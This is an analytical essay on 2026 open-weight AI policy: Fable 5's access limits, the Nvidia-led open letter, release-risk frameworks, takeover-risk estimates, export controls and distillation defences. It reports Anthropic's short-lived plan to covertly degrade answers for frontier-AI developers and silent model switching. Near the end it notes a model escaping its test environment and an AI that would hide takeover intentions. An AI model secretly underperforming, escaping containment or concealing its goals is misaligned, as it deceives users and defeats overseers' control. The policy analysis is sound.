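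The case for owning a model has stronger evidence. In June 2026 the White House flagged a security vulnerability, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the government imposed export controls that forced the Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Customers who had built products on Fable had to find a replacement. Someone running downloaded weights on their own machines could have carried on. They would also have had more privacy. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that everyone who used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. People who run downloaded weights on a rented server get less of this protection.

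Competition from open models also has visible effects. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted in Willison (2026), says that leading companies have only a few months after a release before rivals catch up and squeeze their profit margins. Open models lag behind closed ones by about the same amount of time. The benefit of this competition lasts only if someone keeps publishing strong models, and the companies that do so may run short of money.

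Hosted models are hard for independent safety researchers to study. 钟 (2026) explains in *一份联名信撕裂AI圈* that outsiders see mainly the final answer, so they can't easily tell whether a change came from the weights, the hidden instructions or a filter. When testers used Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding tool, a filter passed some of their questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch only in a separate log. A tester who didn't search the log would have credited Fable with another model's answers. Researchers with the weights can also edit individual layers, as Proud and Fram did. But Proud and Fram were much better at finding weaknesses than at fixing them, which limits this argument for open release.

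The evidence is mixed on whether giving many people access to AI strengthens defence. Open models helped Hugging Face fight off an attack, but one also broke into six versions of Firefox, and attackers may have a much greater advantage in biology.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It had the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but it had extra safeguards. If a user asked about hacking or dangerous biology, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

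Page 13 of the 319-page system card, the safety document published with the model, described a different treatment for people building frontier models. Fable would still answer their requests, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell them it was doing this. The affected work included systems for training a model on many machines and AI chip design. Anthropic listed three possible methods: rewriting the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and retraining a small part of the model. It expected the restrictions to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

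Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the reason was concern about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the company wanted to stop those most willing to break that rule.

Researchers objected within hours. Lambert wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is itself misaligned, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible filter, as it had for biology. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Ball says the policy greatly strengthened the case that companies exaggerate AI dangers to justify monopoly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that others worried about academic testing and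 public-interest research. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, even purely competitive ones, to keep rivals from using its best model, but that hiding the limits was a serious mistake.

Anthropic gave way late on 10 June and apologised.

| | Policy at release | Policy after the retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted work | Frontier model development | Frontier model development |
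| Result in Anthropic's apps | A weakened answer from Fable 5 | An answer from Opus 4.8 |
| Result for developers connecting their own software | A weakened answer from Fable 5 | A refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback model |
| Notice to the user | None | Every time |

Anthropic made the limits visible but kept them. According to a statement in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it had hidden them because people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a visible one takes longer to make robust. Hidden limits could be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests, so the change meant more false alarms, at least at first. Anthropic also gave a reason that had little to do with safety research. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that it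 didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with the United States, for example by optimising their own chips.

The limits still apply to the newer Fable 5.2, with Opus 5 as the fallback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless machine learning work can also trigger them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* names one programme through which biologists can apply for looser safeguards and another for security researchers, but none for AI researchers.

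The restrictions mostly don't cover small self-improvement loops run at home. They matter more to an outside organisation that wants to build a large model, because it can't use the best public AI for the hardest parts of the job, while Anthropic's own staff can.

### Howard's rule for the leading laboratory

Howard replied by proposing that the laboratory with the top-ranked model must not use it for frontier research, and that everyone else must have access to it. By definition, Howard wrote, the frontier would then not advance, and no dangerous imbalance of power would develop. In the same thread, which Willison reproduces, Howard denied wanting to slow self-improvement and called for opening it up to as many people as possible. The rule is aimed at companies that do want a slowdown, and Howard thinks they should start by slowing themselves.

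The frontier would still advance under this rule, because the leading laboratory would keep its staff, computers and older models. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that about 80% of the increase is due to AI. As a rough guess, then, Anthropic's pace without any AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier level, or 40% slower than it is now. That would mean AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2), which is consistent with Anthropic's own finding. In the system cards for both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

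The other laboratories would meanwhile be using the best model. Imagine a group of them with equal computing power. Each gains 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index with the best model's help, and 9 points, or 40% less, without AI. The leader gains 9 a year until another laboratory passes it. The rule then restricts the new leader and frees the old one, which can now use its rival's model. If *n* laboratories take turns in front, the rule restricts each of them for 1/*n* of the time, so

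yearly gain at the frontier = 15 − 6/*n*

With two laboratories, the frontier advances by 12 points a year, 20% slower than without the rule. With five, it advances by 13.8 points, only 8% slower. Better AI would increase the slowdown, but two laboratories taking turns would still advance at half speed even if neither could make progress without the best model.

Howard's claim about power is more convincing. The rule would keep any laboratory from getting far ahead by using a model nobody else had. But it would also make the race closer, and in a close race no developer can easily stop to fix a safety problem. It would also require companies to share their best models immediately, including ones with dangerous hacking skills, like the Mythos models Anthropic first held back. Unless inspectors could see inside a company, it could evade the rule by not releasing its best model, which would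 then go unranked.

One startup, Mirendil, is already trying to open up self-improvement, as Howard wants. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta co-founded it after leaving Anthropic in January 2026, and investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia value it at $1 billion. According to *Don’t Be Afraid of Self-Improving AI, Says a16z-Backed Startup Mirendil* (Wright, 2026), it plans to build self-improving AI for outside developers, so that a laboratory working on drugs or robots doesn't have to become a frontier AI company first. Neyshabur also criticised Fable's limits, which restrict the kind of work Mirendil wants to spread. A specialised model for chemistry needs far less computing power than a new frontier model, so many organisations could achieve this part of Howard's aim.

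### The open letter of July 2026

The dispute moved to Washington a month later, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Moonshot denied that K3 was a distilled copy. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, also doubts that K3 could have been distilled from Fable 5, which had been public only briefly and was offline for part of that time.

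Nvidia published the open letter on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models are not safe by default either, since attackers can breach them and the models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If the world relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. They asked the government to avoid premature restrictions and to treat distillation as a normal technique, leaving unlawful copying to targeted laws and contracts.

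None of the open-weights letter's first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the following weekend, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. By 2 August there were 235 signatories, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising the effort. A closed developer could sign without giving up much, because the letter committed nobody to publishing any weights.

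Anthropic didn't sign the letter. On 27 July Dario Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He rejected the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, along with the assumption about defenders discussed earlier. He added that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

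Amodei's main worry is also about concentrated power. He fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. Neither publishing other models nor banning open release would prevent this, so he would rather restrict chips and large-scale distillation.

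Each side accused the other of protecting its income. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, was among those who said Anthropic was using safety to defend its business model. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that depend on customers paying for closed models. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) also examines the signatories' interests. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open models. Microsoft rents out servers and doesn't want to depend on OpenAI alone. Meta can use free models to undercut rivals' subscriptions, and the investment firms own startups that can't afford to train their own. The Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser asked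 when Nvidia would open CUDA, the software that ties developers to its chips, and what Microsoft's position meant for Windows and Office.

Fortune (2026) concludes that everyone in the debate has a business interest. That helps explain who signed, but doesn't show whose claims are true. The concessions are more useful evidence, because each side had a reason not to make them. Nvidia and its allies admitted that nobody can recall released weights. Amodei admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies, including his own, but would not address his most serious security concerns.

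### Who gains power from public weights

The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, and Masnick expects an open model to become shared infrastructure, as the Linux operating system did. The comparison works for using a model but not for producing the next one. A programmer with the Linux source code can write an improved version on a laptop, whereas anyone who has Kimi K3's weights can retrain it but would need a data centre to train a successor from scratch.

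Brown's explanation to investors helps separate the two parts of a company's advantage:

effective compute = physical compute × compute multipliers

By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic has about 900,000 times as much research hardware as someone with one gaming card. If it also had private methods that made that hardware ten times as effective, its advantage would be nine million to one. Publishing those methods would bring it back to 900,000 to one. Publishing only the weights would do less, because other people couldn't tell from them how the company trained the model.

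Equal access to a model also wouldn't give people equal use of it. One copy of Kimi K3 fills 44 gaming cards, and a year of Anthropic's computing budget would buy enough cards for about 200,000 copies. If AI workers become a source of economic or military power, the owner of 200,000 copies will have far more power than someone with one copy, even though both have the same weights.

The gain from open release therefore depends on what hardware someone already has.

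| Who has the weights | What they gain | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A person with one gaming card | A private assistant that nobody can withdraw, and small improvement loops | Room for the best open models |
| A university or company with several servers | A model some months behind the frontier, which it can study and alter | The means to train a frontier model |
| A company or state with $80 million for graphics cards | AI researchers that no supplier can cut off, and a chance at a 10²⁶-operation training run | Experiments on the scale of the leading companies |

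Open weights spread power mainly from a handful of companies to a larger number of organisations. Individuals benefit indirectly, because they can choose among more suppliers and no single company can set the price of ordinary AI work. A university that can study a company's previous model can also publish findings the company would rather not disclose. These effects limit a company's power but don't remove its lead.

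They would weaken if self-improvement took off. In the earlier example, the gap in ability tripled while the lag stayed at four months, so an open model four months behind would be a much poorer match for the leader's newest one. The leader could also download every open model and use what it learned from them while keeping its own advances private.

The argument about concentration of power therefore supports open release as protection against dependence. It is a much weaker reason to expect that public weights would stop a company or state that already had self-improving AI, because stopping one would take computing power or authority over the people who have it.

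### Other ways to share access

One alternative is to share computing power. The letter's signatories ask the government to expand access to computing for startups and researchers, and to pay for shared training data, tools and tests. The 40,000 gaming cards priced earlier could complete a 10²⁶-operation run in a year, and would cost a government less than 0.5% of Anthropic's annual spending on computing.

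Dividing the cards among many research groups would leave each with too little computing power to train a frontier model. If 400 groups shared them equally, each would have 100 cards and could do about 2.5 × 10²³ calculations in a year, a seventh of what it takes to train the 30-billion-weight model used as an example earlier. That would be enough for a great deal of safety research and many specialised models. To build a frontier model, the groups would have to pool their shares and agree on a single project.

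The operators of a public computing centre can refuse dangerous projects and watch for misuse, which nobody can do with downloaded weights. But they also decide who gets to use the centre. The government that forced Fable offline could do the same to a national computing centre, so people who fear the state more than the companies would gain little from one. A centre run jointly by several countries would be harder for any one of them to control.

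Another alternative is to guarantee access to closed models. A law or contract could require companies to serve customers on equal terms, give reasons for refusals, hear appeals and warn people before withdrawing a model. Fable 5 users won one of these protections by protesting. For AI research, a company could add a programme for vetted outsiders, like the ones Anthropic already has for biology and security. Filters and account bans would still work, so this would protect against misuse far better than open release.

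Companies have some commercial reason to agree. Ball points out that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies a government allows. But if a model can speed up its maker's own research, keeping it private may be worth more than selling it.

Guaranteed access helps less with privacy and research. Customers would still send their data to the company, and a government order could still shut the service down. Researchers could study the weights on the company's machines, but the company might redact their evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's. A guarantee would also have to cover models a company uses internally before their release, because outsiders would otherwise lack equal access to the model that does the most to build its successor.

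## How to decide whether to release a model

Public computing centres and guaranteed access give developers alternatives to publishing weights, but they still have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. Most start from marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it, and their estimate depends on what they compare the model with.

### Compared with what?

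Safety engineers traditionally judge a risk by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers increasingly compare the risk with a baseline instead, but they use different baselines. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November 2026, shows how much the choice of baseline matters.

| Baseline | What Kimi K3.1 Pro added in hacking |
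|---|---|
| Ordinary tools, such as search engines | A great deal, because the model can write working attacks |
| Moonshot's previous open model | A rise from 33% to 81% on Moonshot's test |
| GLM-5.3, a strong open model from August | Probably less, because GLM-5.3 could already build complete attacks |
| The best closed models | Little or no new ability, since a restricted Anthropic model from June did about as well |

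Moonshot said it aimed not to push hacking ability beyond the frontier, which fits the last row. But only selected partners could use that Anthropic model. A closed model is a fair baseline only for the help an attacker could get from it with its safeguards on.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that added risk should be measured as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns against counting models that competitors are expected to release when estimating added risk. If two developers are each about to release an equally dangerous model, each can conclude that its own release adds no risk because the other will go ahead anyway. Both then release their models, although together they could have prevented the harm. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025),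 Google DeepMind's safety framework allows this kind of reasoning, since the company can use marginal risk relative to competitors to justify a deployment.

### How small risks add up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a further objection: many releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk can add up to a large one. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year, and developers may publish any model that raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. If every release uses the full allowance, then

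yearly risk after n releases = 1% × 1.1^n

| Releases so far | Yearly risk | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1 points |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.24 points |
| 20 | 6.7% | 0.6 points |
| 30 | 17.4% | 1.6 points |

The thirtieth release adds about 16 times as much risk as the first, yet it passes the same test. A fixed ceiling on total risk would prevent this. With a ceiling of 1.5%, the fifth release would fail.

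Real releases won't all use the full allowance. A model that only equals one already available adds very little risk, and better defences can lower the total. But the example shows why *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open release with the last a "slippery slope". A fixed ceiling is harder to use because nobody can yet estimate the total risk well. It also seems unfair to the fifth developer, whose model may be no worse than the four before it.

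### A framework for open weights

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, published a procedure for deciding whether to release a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure only to open models whose dangerous abilities approach the frontier.

The developer first tests for the worst harm someone could do with the weights. Testers need full access to the model so they can retrain and edit it as an attacker might. They then compare the results with existing tools and models. If the developer changes the training data, the training methods or the tools the model can use, it must repeat the affected tests. A model more capable than the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below that level needs much less.

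The tests have to allow for four kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | What they can do with the weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model and use ready-made tricks to get past its refusals |
| Skilled developers | Retrain or edit it on one server with public tools |
| Professional teams | Retrain it fully and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's |

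These groups can help one another. A professional team can remove a model's refusals and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

Zhang describes attackers in more detail, by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would write these assumptions down before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. That would make it harder for a developer to dismiss an unwelcome result by deciding afterwards that the assumed attacker was unrealistic.

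Finally, the developer places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish a green model in full. It can release a yellow model in stages, limit access to vetted users or offer the model only through its own service. A red model has crossed a line, such as a specified level of danger in hacking or biology, and the developer suspends its release until it re-evaluates the model. If a model turns out to be red after release, the developer can only ask hosting sites and others to limit the damage.

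The yellow zone is the weak point, because developers have to judge whether a model's abilities, its likely users and the places where people will run it together pose more risk than society can handle. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this. They cite Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice, although it gave Z.AI's security partners weeks at most to prepare.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has more definite limits for hacking. Testers give a model a set of simple challenges, with ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta treats the risk as high until harder tests are complete. The rating stays high if, for example, the model can exploit a critical flaw in popular software. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox nearly fit that description, although Meta counts a flaw as critical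 only if exploiting it could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

Meta deploys a high-risk model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. Few safeguards still work once a model's weights are released, so in practice Meta would probably keep a high-risk model closed. Z.AI published a model that Meta might have had to withhold under its own rules.

### Tiers between open and closed

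*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had already criticised this inconsistency. In May 2025 Anthropic restricted Claude Opus 4, partly because it might help people make biological weapons. Two months later, an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined benchmark. General benchmarks don't measure biological risk directly, but companies were applying very different standards to models of similar ability.

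Özcan and colleagues would keep most models open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, after applying much as they now do for genetic data from UK Biobank. Other researchers could run experiments on it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no arrangement is safe enough, the developer would keep the model private. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and tests.

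With restricted downloads, as with genetic databases, one careless or dishonest user can leak the file. If 1,000 researchers each have an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. A sandbox is much safer because the weights stay with the host, though it gives researchers less freedom.

In their early case for restraint, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some highly capable models expected soon could be too dangerous to publish, and that developers could provide many of the benefits in other ways. The danger was mostly a forecast then, but open models can now carry out serious attacks on their own.

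But restraint by a few companies now achieves less. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. Recent estimates put the gap at 2 to 10 months. A company that withholds a model therefore delays public access to similar capabilities by less than it once would have, unless the developers of open models show restraint too. Z.AI's participation in a framework that includes suspending releases is a small sign that they might.

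### Three possible rules

People who disagree about open release often disagree about what to do while the risks are uncertain. They tend to favour one of three rules, each based on different assumptions.

| Rule | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Test first and withhold dangerous models | Tests can find what attackers could later do, and other developers also withhold |
| Wait until defenders are ready | Defenders can fix the problem in time, and someone can tell when they have |
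| Permit release until a serious incident | A small disaster comes before a large one, and restrictions still help afterwards |

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the American company Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models before releasing them. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. These versions were no more dangerous than existing open models, so the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. The process was careful for models below the frontier, but its baseline was other open models, which allows risk to build up as in the earlier example.

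Testing gives less assurance about the most capable models. According to Zhang, Anthropic could not rule out in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, and warned that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be impossible. Developers who withhold every model they can't show to be safe may end up withholding all of the best ones, while those who keep publishing until a test proves danger will sometimes find it too late.

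Thinking Machines favours the second rule for stronger models. A developer would first let vetted defenders use the model, then open it to the public through a monitored service, and publish the weights only when the evidence supported it. At an intermediate stage, customers could retrain the model on the developer's servers, which would give them many of the benefits of open weights while still letting the developer revoke access. Thinking Machines admits it doesn't yet know how to measure defenders' readiness. A developer could count the machines that have installed fixes for the flaws its model found, but this would miss flaws that nobody had looked for.

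The rule works best for hacking, where defenders can finish much of the work in months. In biology, preparation could take years, so the rule would amount to a long ban. The rule also depends on competitors waiting, because defenders lose their extra time as soon as anyone publishes a similar model.

In the Astral Codex Ten post discussed earlier, Scott Alexander proposes something like the third rule, though as advice to campaigners more than to developers. He argues that the public resists sacrifices to prevent a disaster but demands action as soon as a small one happens. Open weights have many committed supporters, so a campaign for an early ban would use up political goodwill and probably fail. He would save that effort for dangers where the first warning would come too late. Waiting would also give supporters a chance to prove him wrong, which he thinks they deserve because open weights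 are the only way people can truly own their AI.

This is a reasonable bet for hacking, since attacks are frequent and most do limited damage, but it is much riskier for biology. It also means that the victims of the first incident suffer because everyone else was uncertain, which Alexander acknowledges sounds callous.

### Is some deadly misuse worth accepting?

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after Opus 4 came out, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that releasing open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would probably cause many deaths, but might still do more good than harm.

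The estimate is about 100,000 expected deaths a year, but it is very uncertain. Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very large pandemic. Greenblatt puts the death toll of Covid-19 at around 30 million, and open models might raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by a little over 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require a larger increase or some chance of a much deadlier disease.

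Against this, Greenblatt sets the risk that far more capable AI will later take over, which could kill most people or everyone. Open weights help researchers outside the big companies study how to make AI safe, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that is

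0.2 × 8.2 billion = 1.64 billion expected deaths

If a year of open release caused 100,000 deaths, that would be about 1/16,000 of the later toll. The release would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the later toll by a larger fraction.

The same calculation is also the best reason to distrust the conclusion. If open release made the later disaster more likely by one part in 16,000, it would double the expected deaths. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the conclusion depends on whether open models help safety more than they help people build dangerous AI. Greenblatt recognises that they do some of both.

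A commenter on the post also doubted the benefit to research, observing that safety researchers had hardly used the largest DeepSeek models and mostly worked with small ones. If that is still true, developers could withhold the largest models for longer with little loss to research. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain. It would also be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

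Greenblatt doesn't recommend publishing such models, and thinks a company that did so without a legitimate outside decision would be acting aggressively. Greenblatt advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against these releases, but to press companies to keep their safety promises and publicly call for better screening of synthetic DNA orders. That advice changes once models can speed up algorithmic progress by about 1.5 times, or can copy themselves and survive without human help, because Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful at that point.

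### A threshold for AI research

A developer could measure AI research ability in several ways. The easiest is to test whether a model can run an improvement loop on a small model, but people can already run such loops at home, and any model that programs well could pass. Greenblatt's measure, the speedup of research as a whole, is closer to the danger. By the rough estimate given earlier, AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times faster by October 2026, though METR's range of results allows for a much smaller effect. If the estimate is right and an open model matches Anthropic's within four to ten months, open models could reach Greenblatt's threshold in 2027.

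A speedup inside Anthropic is weak evidence of what someone with less computing power could do with the same model. A better test for open release would be to give teams a fixed computing budget and compare their progress using the new model with their progress using the best model already available for download. Testers could repeat this with the resources of a single developer, a professional team and a large company. The tests would take months and a lot of computing power, and they would still miss improvements from tools that people invent later.

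Six of the twelve company frameworks listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covered AI research: OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's, Amazon's, Microsoft's and Magic's. Most of these companies keep their strongest models closed. OpenAI published gpt-oss, but in its worst-case tests it trained the model for biology and hacking, not AI research.

Meta's framework comes closest to setting a threshold for open release. Meta applies the same standards to open and closed models, and the framework lists autonomous AI research as an ability that could lead to a loss of control. Meta means that a model can consistently complete tasks representative of an AI researcher's work without help. In August 2026 the company published the weights of a new model, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*,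 lists loss of control among the risks Meta assessed.

Meta warns that AI development could outpace a company's ability to test new models. This danger arises mainly inside the laboratory doing the research. But after an open release, other organisations could use the model to speed up their own research, and some may have no tests at all.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, though the red lines they borrow from an earlier framework do cover it. Leaving it out is reasonable when considering today's home users, but harder to defend when considering companies and governments that could afford to build a dangerous successor.

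Marginal risk is also a poor guide to loss of control. Researchers can estimate how many cyberattacks would happen without AI and how many a model would add. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), loss of control has no such baseline. A developer would need to decide how much total risk is acceptable, which it can avoid doing when it compares models.

### Waiting for a loss of control

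Alexander excludes AI takeover from his rule. A capable AI that wanted power would hide its intentions until it expected to win, so the first clear incident might be a successful takeover. Even if the AI made a mistake that gave people some warning, they might need years of alignment research before they could respond.

Weaker systems may fail more visibly. In July 2026 one OpenAI model escaped its test environment and others attacked Hugging Face, without causing a catastrophe. These models were closed, but a similar accident with an open one could provide a warning. To act on it, governments and developers would have to agree beforehand which events should stop further releases, such as a model copying itself to other people's servers. Otherwise, they could argue at length after each accident about whether it was serious enough to stop releases.

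Stopping new releases would also leave the existing copies in place. If an open model escaped control, someone would have to find the computers running it to stop it, and other people could start new copies from the same weights.

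## What governments can still control

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. A government couldn't have Kimi K3 switched off this way, because nobody has a list of the computers that hold it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help with open models, but only at the right chokepoints. Governments could try to apply controls at several points, from the companies that make chips to the owner of a gaming PC.

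### Chips

Frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and few companies can make them. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. In his July statement, published by Anthropic, Amodei asks the US government to withhold chipmaking equipment from China too and to act against smuggling. He argues that without American chips China can't build more powerful models than the United States.

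A company that can't buy chips can rent them abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, sells Chinese companies computing time in Southeast Asian data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against such arrangements, according to KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra case-by-case licensing. A customer could still conceal its identity by renting through a company registered elsewhere, so the rule's effect depends largely on how carefully the data centres check.

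Developers can also get more from the chips they have. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek built highly competitive open models anyway. The controls may even encourage open release. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Chinese companies short of chips struggle to serve customers while training their next models. If a company publishes its model's weights, others can supply the computers to run it.

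### Why limits on training compute weaken

A government can also regulate anyone whose training run exceeds a certain size. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. China's draft export rules set the threshold at 10²⁶. Such thresholds are easy to state, and developers know before starting a run whether it will exceed them.

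But the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. If it falls sixfold a year, the number of calculations needed to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today will fall as follows.

| Years from now | Compute needed | Gaming cards needed for a one-year run | Price of the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 40,000 | $80 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6,700 | $13 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | $2.2 million |
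| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 185 | $370,000 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 31 | $62,000 |

The training compute needed for the same ability would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. At the 1.57-fold yearly improvement that Patel and Han measured without distillation, it would take five years.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training run was well above the EU's compute threshold and Kimi K2.5's was below it, but the two models scored almost the same on Epoch's capabilities index.

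A regulator could lower the limit each year to keep covering models with the same ability, but the rule would then apply to more and more universities and small companies. A fixed limit works better for rules about the most capable models at any given time, because the largest training runs keep growing. It is therefore better suited to requiring leading laboratories to watch for loss of control internally than to banning models that can write attacks.

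According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, China's draft also covers models with more than two trillion weights and models whose ability ranks in the global top ten. The ranking doesn't go out of date as methods improve, but a dangerous model would drop out of the top ten once enough better ones appeared, even though it would be just as dangerous. EU regulators can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users, which is more flexible but requires somebody to notice the model first.

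These limits are all far too high to cover a self-improving AI run on a home computer. A gaming graphics card running for a full year does about one four-thousandth of the calculations needed to reach the EU's limit.

### Distillation

Amodei also wants governments to act against industrial-scale distillation, since it lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. So far, American companies have done more about it than their government. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes the defences that Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which had let them extract Claude's reasoning. It also built a system to detect bulk extraction, reduced suspects' quotas and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic says these measures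 cut the amount of extractable reasoning text by 90 to 99%.

That figure covers only Claude. Anthropic asked other providers to adopt similar defences, because distillers will otherwise move to the least protected service. A government could require every provider to adopt them, but by mid-October the US executive branch had no comprehensive policy on distillation. David Sacks suggested that the companies' own defences reduced the need for one. Such a rule would not help once a strong open model existed, because anyone could run it privately and train on its answers without an account.

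### Testing before release

Governments could require developers to test a model before publishing it. Amodei supports mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes treating Chinese models the same as any others. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk. Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. His criticism is partly fair for limits on distillation, which would weaken open models. But a testing rule would block only the models that failed, although the cost of testing could also deter small developers.

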